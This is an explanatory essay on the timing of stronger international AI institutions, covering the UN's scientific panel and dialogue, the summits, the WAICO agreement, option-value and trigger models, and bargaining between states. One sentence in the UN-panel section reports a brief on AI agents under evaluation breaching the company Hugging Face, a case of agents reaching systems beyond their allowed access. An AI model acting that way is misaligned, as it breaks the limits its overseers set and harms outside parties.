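# When to strengthen international AI institutions: timing, triggers, and the costs of acting too early or too late

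## What international AI institutions do now, and what a heavier one would do

International AI institutions are bodies through which governments work together on artificial intelligence. They assess the science, bring ministers and companies together, work on common technical rules, or help countries that lack the technology obtain it. Most are very new. The United Nations set up an expert panel and an annual forum on AI in August 2025, and in July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a separate organisation. No worldwide body has a published power to inspect an AI company or penalise a state.

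Governments must now decide whether and when to create a stronger international AI institution. The decision mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of these systems, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

### From assessment to enforcement

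*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that an international AI body could perform. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. Ordering the functions by how much each one requires of a state is useful for deciding when to strengthen an institution.

| Function | What the body does | Example outside AI |
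|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Experts summarise what researchers know and leave the response to governments | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Convening | Governments meet, discuss and issue declarations | G20, a forum of large economies |
| Standard-setting | States or experts agree on common rules | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Monitoring and verification | Outsiders check whether a state or company does what it has agreed to do | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites |
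| Enforcement | The body or its members impose a cost on those who break the rules | Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering and asks others to treat dealings with them as risky |
| Sharing benefits (a separate branch) | The body spreads access, skills or money | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries |

A heavier institution is an international body that sets standards, verifies compliance or enforces rules, which are more binding functions than assessment and discussion. It is heavier because its members give up more. A scientific panel needs experts and a small staff, whereas inspectors need access to models, computing centres and records that companies treat as trade secrets and governments treat as matters of national security. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult,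 though they add that the great powers may share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. The problem with standard-setting is speed, because rules that take years to negotiate may describe systems that nobody uses any more.

Institutions do not have to progress through the table in order. The private standards organisations ISO and IEC already write AI standards but have no inspectors to check compliance. The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and monitors its use.

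Sharing benefits is separate because it can accompany any level of control. It includes capacity building (training people and building infrastructure), pooled computing and funds. Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that access to advanced AI could induce states to accept rules. They also note that a general-purpose system that helps a country's hospitals may help somebody else build a weapon, and that wider distribution makes this risk harder to manage.

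*International AI Institutions* describes ways to add a function without creating a new organisation. A state can regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad, as with export controls on chips. Lawyers can apply existing international law to AI, or governments can widen the mandate of an agency they already have. According to the review, states have recently tended to extend old rules and bodies, and people who propose a new agency based on a decades-old model often underestimate how much conditions have changed.

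### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the UN's two AI bodies through one resolution, A/RES/79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel's remit excludes military AI. It writes one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and may add thematic briefs. It published its first brief in September 2026, on a breach of the company Hugging Face by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI (announced in the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

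The resolution does not set a budget. It calls on the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources" and encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily and publicly.

The Assembly agreed to create the Panel, but the vote to appoint its members, for terms running from February 2026 to February 2029, was not unanimous. The United States asked for a recorded vote, in which 117 states voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegation called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

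The Panel cannot tell governments what to do, and nothing in the resolution lets it demand data or access to a model from a company. The second limit probably matters more, because much of the evidence about a frontier system is held by the firm that built it, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without anyone's permission. *International AI Institutions* summarises an argument by Bak-Coleman and others, who expected restricted data to make a panel on digital technology harder to run than the climate panel. The AI panel also had far less to build on than the climate panel, which, according to Roberts in the same review, had almost two decades of multilateral assessments behind it when governments made it formal.

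Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, and a fuller one is due in 2027. The members wrote that institutions for independent assessment of capabilities and risks "remain embryonic", as quoted in The Indian Express article *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told reporters that policymakers often get evidence too late. She also said that the members had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National. That rule makes the findings hard to dismiss, but it also makes the Panel poor at giving early warning, because findings that most experts already accept are seldom new.

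The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting open to governments, companies and civil society. Under the UN General Assembly's terms, it lasts up to two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The first full meeting opened in Geneva in July 2026. It drew representatives of 170 countries and more than 4,000 participants, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). Each meeting produces a non-binding summary written by two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the 2027 meeting must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, as material for a later UN review.

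### The summits and what grew out of them

An older group of bodies began with the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host government invites the participants, and the meeting ends with a declaration and sometimes voluntary promises from companies. The summits have no means of checking whether those promises are kept.

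The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and had its first full edition in January 2025. Bengio chairs this too. The report assesses the science without making policy recommendations, and like the UN panel it depends on what companies and researchers choose to disclose.

The network of national AI safety and security institutes comes closest to practical testing. The United States convened it in 2024, and China was not among the founders. Its members are government bodies that study and evaluate advanced models and compare their methods. The network cannot order a company to submit a model or a government to act on a result, and any legal power belongs to the individual states.

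Existing international AI institutions have less formal structure than an ordinary international organisation. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) scores fifteen AI bodies and instruments, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The Bletchley and Seoul summits got two points. The network of institutes got three, as did the UN's panel and dialogue taken together. Only the European Union's AI Act got all five, and it is a regional law with public authorities to apply it. The scores measure formal structure rather than power, so the Global Partnership on AI, a club of mostly advanced economies, gets four points even though it cannot compel anyone to act.

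### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. China's foreign minister and representatives of 28 other states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). This status gives it a firmer legal basis than a series of summits has.

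WAICO's tasks are lighter than its legal form might suggest. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an account from a telecommunications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists the main ones as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. The Kazakh government's summary, in Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, adds the aim of narrowing the gap in AI development between countries and limits the work to civilian uses. So WAICO belongs partly under standard-setting and partly under sharing benefits. None of these accounts mentions inspections or penalties.

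The first signatories to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) included Russia, Brazil, ten African states and twelve Asian ones, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. No member of the G7 or the European Union joined them, according to The Business Times's *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that by 9 November 2026 the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. He described the organisation as still being set up.

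It is less clear whether the agreement is now in force. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November 2026 as the date of entry into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting the agreement, so it may have confused the two. Either way, members have held a first meeting in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

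Guey and colleagues, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro before the signing, gave WAICO one point out of five for institutional machinery because it had not defined who would pay or who would decide. The signing has since produced a charter and a list of members. The paper's larger claim is that no established multilateral body combines three features of WAICO's design: membership open to any state, no test of political values, and an agenda that puts development first. Guey and colleagues compared WAICO's founding statements, which tend to describe a new body favorably, with other bodies' negotiated legal texts, so the claim is about what WAICO is meant to be.

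### Sharing the benefits

The case for this branch starts with the uneven distribution of computing power. In 2025 the United States held 75 per cent of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters and China held 15 per cent, according to the UN panel's figures reported in The Indian Express. The rest of the world held the remaining 10 per cent.

International efforts to change this are mostly at the announcement stage. In July 2026, the UN launched an AI for Good Global Commission with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the commission's job is to widen access and build trust, and that it has no regulatory role. The organisers modelled it on a 2010 broadband commission, which he takes as an example of the limits of voluntary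 initiatives because 2.2 billion people are still offline. A proposed UN fund for AI had no start date or set size in July 2026. The president of the General Assembly told Donmez that the proposal would go to the session beginning in September and that it was too early to discuss figures.

### Triggers, alarms and lead time

The example of a town on a river can explain a few terms that recur in discussions of when to build a heavier institution. The town council watches a gauge under the bridge and has agreed to hire pumps and put up a temporary barrier if the water reaches three metres.

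The water level is the **indicator**, a measured quantity or recorded event that people use to judge whether a condition has been met. The three-metre rule is the **trigger**, a condition agreed in advance that starts a stated step when it is met. If the barrier takes eight hours to put up, the **lead time** is eight hours. For an institution, lead time runs from the decision to build it to the day it can do its work. A **false alarm** occurs if the river reaches three metres and then falls back, and the town has paid for pumps it did not need. A **missed alarm** occurs if the flood comes up through the drains while the gauge reads two metres. It also occurs if the gauge reaches three metres only two hours before the water is in the streets, because the town floods even though the trigger worked.

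Setting up existing AI bodies has taken more than a year. In September 2024, the General Assembly decided to establish a scientific panel of 40 experts with no powers. It took eleven months to settle the terms and about six more to seat the members, and the preliminary report appeared just over 21 months after the decision. WAICO took almost a year to go from proposal to signature, and four months later its host was still setting it up. An inspectorate would have to do all of this and then recruit inspectors, agree on what they may see, and work out methods for checking.

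### The open question

When do the benefits of adding another function outweigh the drawbacks, and who decides? In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI said it was too early to create an AI agency. In July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait to set common rules. Both could be right, since governments can set common rules without creating an agency.

The second half of the question, where governments would agree on a heavier function, is at least as hard. WAICO includes China but not the United States, and the network of institutes began with the United States but without China. Both countries belong to the UN, but the United States voted against the members of the UN's panel. The two countries announced their own dialogue in September 2026, as The Business Times notes, and other states do not take part in it. Governments could agree on a heavier function in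 any of these, and each would give a different set of states a say.

The UN General Assembly will review the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Panel and the Dialogue, in the session that begins in September 2027. It may then decide whether the two continue on their present terms.

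## Decision models: when waiting costs more than acting

When governments review the UN's AI bodies in 2027, they will not know how dangerous frontier AI is going to be. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when to commit now and when to wait and learn more, mostly in decisions about land, forests and pollution. Their models show which quantities such a decision depends on, though they cannot supply the probability of an AI disaster.

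### What it costs to be early or late

An institution created early may have the wrong target. Suppose governments create an inspectorate to monitor enormous training runs, and developers then learn to reach the same capabilities with small ones. The inspectors would have little left to inspect, and changing their mandate would require the consent of member governments that had grown comfortable with the old one. Economists call this difficulty of changing course lock-in.

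Early rules can also reduce the benefits of a technology, sometimes before the rules exist. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on implants fell by 35 per cent after courts or lawmakers seemed likely to extend product liability. Large companies may gain from strict rules, since they can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more customers than a new competitor can. If a government persuades many others to prepare for a danger that never comes, it will find it harder to persuade them again.

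The most obvious result of acting too late is harm that an institution would have prevented. Delay can also make control impossible. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can copy them and no inspector can recall the copies. Meanwhile, companies, ministries and customers come to depend on the technology and resist limits on it. If a disaster then forces governments to act, officials may have weeks to design an institution they could have spent years on, and they will probably design it to prevent a repeat of that disaster.

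Delaying a body that shares AI's benefits causes gradual harm. A country without computing power loses a little every year, and no single event marks the loss. Waiting to learn more is less attractive for this kind of body because the losses have already begun.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that while a society can still control a technology, it knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time it knows enough, "control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. People learn about the harm as they use the technology at scale. Over the same years, control weakens through what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which jobs, equipment and habits adjust to the technology until removing it would disrupt them all.

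Genus and Stirling complain that writers often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his advice on living with it. He judged a decision by how soon people could discover a mistake and how much it would cost to correct. If nobody could estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because a mistake would waste less. He also wanted societies to keep several alternatives open and decide in small steps. His warning signs of an inflexible technology included long lead times and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power and the American space shuttle.

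A permanent international inspectorate would show both signs, so the advice applies to the institution as well as to AI. However, Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge did not say how to determine who counts as affected by a technology. For an international body, that means determining which states get a say. The dilemma also doesn't establish how much uncertainty is too much to act on, a question that some arithmetic helps answer.

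### The simplest rule

Suppose that an institution costs K. A danger that would cause a loss L exists with probability p, and the institution would prevent a share e of that loss. Building it saves p × e × L on average, so governments come out ahead if

p > K / (eL)

With K = 10, L = 1,000 and e = 0.2, the institution would prevent a loss of 200 if the danger were real. The bar is 10/200, or 5 per cent. These numbers, like all those below for an AI institution, are illustrative.

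K has to include every cost of acting early, of which salaries and offices may be the smallest. If an inspectorate slowed useful research enough to raise K to 60, the threshold for creating it would be 30 per cent.

People can also agree about the danger and still disagree about the institution. Somebody who puts p at 10 per cent should support the institution if e is 0.2 but oppose it if e is 0.05, which raises the bar to 20 per cent. Ho and colleagues' doubts about monitoring across geopolitical divides are doubts about e, so a person can share them and still be very worried about AI.

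### Adding a chance to learn

The rule above treats the choice as now or never. Suppose instead that a year's wait will reveal whether the danger is real. If it is not, governments save K. If it is, they build a year later than they could have, and with probability q the danger strikes in that year, when an earlier institution would have saved eL. Waiting wins if

(1 − p)K > p·q·e·L

The left side is the average saving from not building against a danger that does not exist, and the right side is the average loss from being late. After rearranging, the threshold for building at once becomes K / (K + qeL). With the same numbers as before, it rises to about 33 per cent if q is 0.1 and falls to about 9 per cent if q is 0.5.

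A government that puts p at 20 per cent would build under the simple rule. But if q is 0.1, waiting a year saves 8 on average against an expected loss of 4, so the government should wait. If q is 0.5, the expected loss rises to 20 and it should build at once. Two governments with the same estimate of p can therefore reasonably disagree about timing if one expects trouble within a year or two and the other within decades.

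The formula counts K even when the danger strikes first, on the view that governments would build after a disaster anyway. If they would not, the bars rise slightly, to about 34 and 10 per cent. Other assumptions matter more:

- A year may teach less than people hope. If there is only an even chance that it will reveal the truth, and governments would otherwise build at the end of it, the bar at q = 0.1 drops from 33 to 20 per cent.
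- Construction takes time. A danger that strikes before even a prompt institution could open does its damage either way. The q that matters is the chance of a strike between the day an institution would open if governments began now and the day it would open if they waited.
- The formula compares average losses. A government that cares especially about the worst case, or that thinks humanity could not recover from it, should set a lower bar.
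- Governments must still be able to agree in a year's time. If the companies and states that oppose control grow stronger in the meantime, K rises or the chance disappears.

The most fragile assumption is that a later institution would be no better than an early one. Suppose that an institution built today would prevent a tenth of the loss, because nobody yet knows what to inspect, and one designed a year later would prevent a fifth. If the early institution is stuck with its first design, waiting is better at every value of p unless q is above one half. If its members can improve the design after a year at no cost, the threshold for building at once falls back to 50 per cent at q = 0.1 and about 17 per cent at q = 0.5. A large part of the argument for waiting therefore applies only to institutions that cannot change.

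### Lead time and the level of a trigger

Even the UN's scientific panel, which has no powers, took about 21 months to go from decision to first report. A trigger has to allow for such delays.

Suppose that an indicator doubles every d months and that building takes T months. During construction the indicator doubles T/d times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). If the institution is to open on the day the indicator reaches the danger level, governments must start building when the indicator stands at

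danger level / 2^(T/d)

One possible indicator is an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose danger begins at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and building the institution takes 24 months. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will double six times during those 24 months, so the trigger must be set at 160/64, or 2.5 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the trigger must be set at about 15 hours. Researchers' estimates of the doubling time have differed by about this much.

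A correctly set trigger will tend to look premature, because few people are alarmed by a system that can do an afternoon's work. Errors in d can also shift the timing by many months. If governments assume d is seven months and it is actually four, they start work when the indicator is at 15 hours, and the indicator reaches 160 hours about 14 months later, ten months before the institution opens. If they assume four months and the truth is seven, the institution opens 18 months early.

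If governments cut the construction time T to 12 months, the trigger rises from 2.5 hours to 20 at the faster doubling rate, and from 15 hours to about 49 at the slower one, so they could decide with much better evidence of what AI systems do. This assumes that the indicator doubles steadily and tracks the danger. If the indicator has already passed the trigger level, governments must build faster, slow the technology or accept a period without protection.

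### Irreversible harm and irreversible institutions

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Its formal treatment in environmental economics goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974). Both papers showed that a planner who replaces an uncertain future with its average will make irreversible decisions too often. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

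*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) illustrates the reasoning with a planner who can preserve a piece of land or permanently develop it in either of two periods. By the second period, the planner will know what each use is worth. Suppose the land will then be worth 60 if developed, and either 100 or 0 if preserved, with equal chances. Preservation averages 50, so a planner who must decide in advance chooses development and expects 60. A planner who waits until the values are known gets 100 half the time and 60 the other half, which averages 80. The difference of 20 is the option value. Developing the land in the first period makes sense only if it earns over 20 more in that period than preserving it would.

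In general, the average of the best outcomes is at least as large as the best of the average outcomes:

E[max(develop, preserve)] ≥ max(E[develop], E[preserve])

This holds even if the planner is not risk-averse. But the option has value only if waiting brings information, as Fisher stresses, and the planner can still act on it.

Irreversible harm from AI is a reason to act early, but a treaty organisation is also hard to reverse. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) examines both kinds of irreversibility at once. Society can't recover the money it sinks into a policy, which is a reason to delay, but it also can't undo some kinds of damage, which is a reason to act sooner.

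In Pindyck's example, a policy costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and stops emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year for the first ten years, after which the figure becomes either $10 or $30. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours acting now by $500 million. When Pindyck adds the choice of waiting ten years, waiting is better by $87 million. If the pollutant disappears at 1 per cent a year instead of 2, so that the damage lasts longer, acting now is better by $162 million. At the original rate of decay, widening the range of possible damage to $0 or $40 makes waiting better by about $500 million.

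A worse worst case favors waiting in Pindyck's example because the average damage stays the same and the policy can still help after ten years if the news is bad. If the news is good, society can skip the policy altogether. This result would not apply to a sudden disaster that left a later institution with nothing to protect.

Pindyck also considers policies whose cost society can partly recover. An AI institution with an expiry date and temporary staff could have that feature. If its members could recover half of K when the danger proves unreal, the threshold in the learning formula would fall from 33 to 20 per cent at q = 0.1, making the institution easier to justify.

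### Does waiting teach anything?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. In the model, the economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If it does, each sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. The damage rises in proportion to the new technology's quality.

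Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster, and each year without one makes it less likely. In their numerical example, the probability starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability falls to about 8 per cent. The best policy is to start adoption in the sectors where damage would be smallest and widen it as confidence grows. If the economy grows by 2 per cent a year under the old technology and 2.6 per cent under the new, full adoption takes about 40 years. If growth under the new technology is 3.8 per cent, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

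If the potential damage is large, a more productive technology calls for slower adoption, because the damage grows with the technology and a short delay gives up little compared with the gains of a long, rapidly growing future. But Acemoglu and Lensman find that a more productive technology calls for faster adoption when the damage is smaller than the technology's output.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and they may begin in the wrong sectors. Taxes tailored to each sector can correct this. A government that cannot tailor its taxes can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. The model assumes a regulator that already exists and costs nothing, so the result supports some restraint on AI but does not show that an international body should impose it.

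Their case for patience also depends on an assumption, already made in the 1970s, that people learn as much by waiting as by acting. In Arrow and Fisher's problem, information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) call this "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise assume that society learns about AI's harms at the same rate however widely companies use it.

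Gans replaces that assumption. In his model, harm is more likely to come to light the more people use AI, and a regulator that permits no use learns nothing. Suppose that in each of two periods AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, damage of 4, and that the second period is given 0.9 times the weight of the first. Without learning, AI is worth adopting only if the probability of harm is below 25 per cent. If full adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and the regulator can then withdraw it, adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of about 39 per cent. Between these two thresholds, the regulator accepts an expected loss in the first period in order to learn whether AI is harmful.

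The table gives Gans's results for early adoption, relative to a world in which regulators cannot learn. An "optimist" is a regulator who expects AI to do more good than harm, based on what is known now, and a "pessimist" expects the opposite.

| Source of learning | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use in the real world | Faster | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
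| Laboratory work, independent of use | Unchanged | Slower for an optimist, unchanged for a pessimist |

Which assumption fits AI depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether a model helps with a dangerous chemical procedure, but the effects of AI on schools or elections will probably appear only when people use it. Learning from use is also a poor plan for harms so severe that there would be no chance to correct course afterward. Gans treats reversible and irreversible adoption as two extremes, and publishing a frontier model is close to the irreversible extreme.

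The same distinction applies to the institution. Governments can learn about the danger while they wait, since laboratories and companies will keep working, but they probably won't learn whether international inspectors can do their job until someone tries inspecting.

### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to early central control for reasons that do not depend on waiting. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they propose resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, meaning a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They defend the idea at greater length in the same institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

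Kapoor and Narayanan argue against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI capabilities in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation took the IAEA, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are public, and models that anyone can download are months behind the best ones. Restrictions would delay the spread of capabilities by a few months at most, unless governments went on to license every release and ban open models. Even then, a cheaper way of training models could undo the whole arrangement, and the next powerful technology would bring demands for the same restrictions.

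They would rather spend the effort on defences that work wherever an attack comes from. Hospitals, schools and power grids could get help finding weaknesses in their software, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully. The internet became safer this way, through better software and rewards for people who report flaws, without governments restricting access to computers.

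In the simple rule, resilience lowers L. If better defences halve the loss from 1,000 to 500, the probability needed to justify building the institution doubles to 10 per cent. Defences are also worth their cost if AI proves harmless, because hospitals still face ordinary criminals.

Kapoor and Narayanan are responding to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI is different because its capabilities emerge in ways that even developers do not foresee. If he is right, defenders may not know what to prepare for. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects the premise of *AI as Normal Technology* but finds that the policy conclusions may be correct, because a country facing an abnormal technology cannot safely slow its own defences.

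Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge some of the difficulties themselves. They expect a rough transition and accept that restricted access might help in the short run. Testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that resilience needs many public bodies to legislate, spend and cooperate, which the American government has been bad at. If building defences takes longer than the few months that restrictions can provide, the two policies complement each other, and a short delay is worthwhile. The lack of a bottleneck is clearer for copying a model than for training a new one, since the United States and China hold most of the world's large computing clusters. Resilience also does not help with an unrecoverable loss.

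The argument is strongest against an institution that licenses models or polices their spread. It is much weaker against one that shares warnings or agrees on testing methods, and it supports one that pays for defences in countries that cannot afford them.

### Building in stages

Governments can also decide in stages. For individual AI systems, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. A similar sequence for an institution might begin with a small team that agrees on what inspectors may see and tests its methods on companies that volunteer. Governments could later decide whether to grant full inspection powers.

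In the first stage, governments buy an option by paying a small sum now for the right, but not the obligation, to finish quickly later. Suppose the institution takes a year to build, and preparations costing 1 of the total 10 would cut the remaining work to six months. If governments prepare now and learn after a year that the danger is real, the institution opens six months later than if they had built it at once. Without preparations, the delay would be a year. Preparing therefore halves the period of extra exposure and roughly halves q.

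Suppose again that the government puts p at 20 per cent, and that the loss from each course is measured against what the government would have done had it known the truth from the start. At q = 0.1, building at once wastes 8 on average, and waiting without preparing leads to 4 in harm. Preparing and then waiting leads to a loss of 2.8, of which 2 is harm and 0.8 is preparations that may prove useless. At q = 0.5, the figures are 8, 20 and 10.8, so the government should build at once. Preparing first is best when the danger is serious but probably not close.

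The small stage also tests whether inspection works, which waiting cannot do. But governments may treat the preparatory team as proof that they have acted and never move to the second stage. The option also loses much of its value if the second stage needs a new treaty that every parliament must ratify, because ratification would use up the time saved on preparation. The founding text would have to settle who decides to proceed, and by what vote. States that dislike the second stage may refuse the first because it leads to the second.

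## Bargaining theory: when states are willing to agree

The calculations in the previous section treat governments as a single planner. In practice, an international institution needs the consent of several governments, each with its own estimate of the danger and its own share of the cost. Suppose again that an institution is worth building once the probability of danger passes 5 per cent. If one of the two leading AI powers puts that probability at 20 per cent and the other at 3 per cent, they will not agree, even if building the institution now would be best for the world as a whole. An agreement is possible only when every state whose consent is essential is willing to join, unless the others pay the reluctant ones.

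### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

People may find it easier to accept a rule before they know whom it will hurt. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan developed this idea, known as the veil of uncertainty, in *The Reason of Rules* (2000; first published 1985). Buchanan's standard example was liability for accidents. Nearly everyone could accept the same rule about who pays, because hardly anyone knows whether they will cause an accident or suffer one (Econlib). People in this example really don't know how the rule will affect them, whereas the philosopher John Rawls asked people to imagine that they did not know their own place in society.

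The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international institutions in *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991). In his version, the veil is anything that makes it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect one's interests over time.

Suppose two states consider a rule that whichever has the more advanced AI must admit inspectors. Under the rule, the leader loses 6 and the follower gains 10. While each state has an even chance of leading, each expects to gain 2, so both should sign. Once a state puts its chance of leading above 62.5 per cent, it expects a net loss from the rule and should refuse. The two states together would still gain 4, so the follower could get the leader to agree if it had something the leader wanted in exchange.

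It may still be fairly uncertain whether the United States or China will lead in AI. Lee Kwang-hyung (2026), a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, cites a Stanford index in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026. But the two governments' beliefs matter more than the true odds. If each is 70 per cent sure that it will lead, both will refuse a rule that would benefit them. Most other states already know that they will not lead, which is one reason they are keener on common rules.

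A thick veil also does little good if governments aren't worried about the danger. The follower's gain of 10 from inspections is the value of protection against that danger. A government that doubts the danger might put that value at 2, and would then expect to lose 2 from the rule even with a 50% chance of leading. Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, writes that almost every major international organisation began with a shared awareness of the problem it was meant to solve. Lee likewise expects cooperation on AI to advance when avoiding a catastrophic threat becomes a shared interest.

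As time passes, evidence of danger makes protection more valuable and states more willing to agree. But states may also learn which of them is ahead, which makes them less willing.

### A long future makes for a hard bargain

Many scholars of international relations have argued that states cooperate more easily if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because others can later punish a state that cheats. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) points out that states must choose an agreement before they can enforce it. Expecting a long relationship makes enforcement easier, but it also gives each state more reason to hold out for better terms.

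For example, two states, A and B, can each race to build frontier AI or keep to an agreed limit. There are two ways to write the limit, one slightly better for A and the other slightly better for B. The table gives illustrative payoffs per year, with A's first.

| | B keeps to the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | 6, 5 on A's terms; 5, 6 on B's terms | −40, 30 |
| **A races** | 30, −40 | 0, 0 |

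Each state does better in the short run by racing, whatever the other does. But if both race, each gets nothing, whereas either version of the limit would have given each at least 5. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Lee also uses to describe the American and Chinese positions.

The threat of retaliation can keep both states to the limit. If both would race forever once either caught the other racing, a state gains from cheating only if it stays hidden for long enough. How long depends on the discount rate, the rate at which a government marks down future benefits. At 10 per cent a year, the state with the worse terms will comply if the other would catch it within about 22 months.

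The states still have to settle the terms. A state that holds out for a year loses 5, the difference between the worse terms and no agreement. If it wins, it gains an extra 1 a year for ever, which is worth 10 today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. Holding out is therefore worthwhile if the other side gives way at a rate of more than 0.5 a year. In the standoff that Fearon analyses, each side concedes at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. Here that rate is 0.5 a year for each side, or 1 a year combined, so the average standoff lasts a year. Fearon's numerical example has the same proportions, and even in its least efficient outcome the states agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time.

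With a discount rate of 2 per cent, winning is worth 50 instead of 10, so both states hold out longer.

| Discount rate | Cheating must come to light within | Average standoff over terms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4 months | 2 months |
| 10 per cent | 22 months | 1 year |
| 2 per cent | 9 years | 5 years |

How much the two sets of terms differ matters even more. If each state got 8 under its preferred terms and 3 under its rival's, instead of 6 and 5, the average standoff at a 10 per cent discount rate would last more than eight years. The agreement would also be more fragile, because the disadvantaged state would have less to lose by cheating, and its rival would have to catch it within about 13 months. A limit on frontier AI could easily be this lopsided. For example, a cap on computing power would tend to preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it took effect.

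Fearon finds the same reasoning in the early Cold War. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this advantage without getting enough in return. He thought the arms race was costly but that the United States could bear the cost for longer than the Soviet Union. A government that believes it is winning the AI race could make the same argument.

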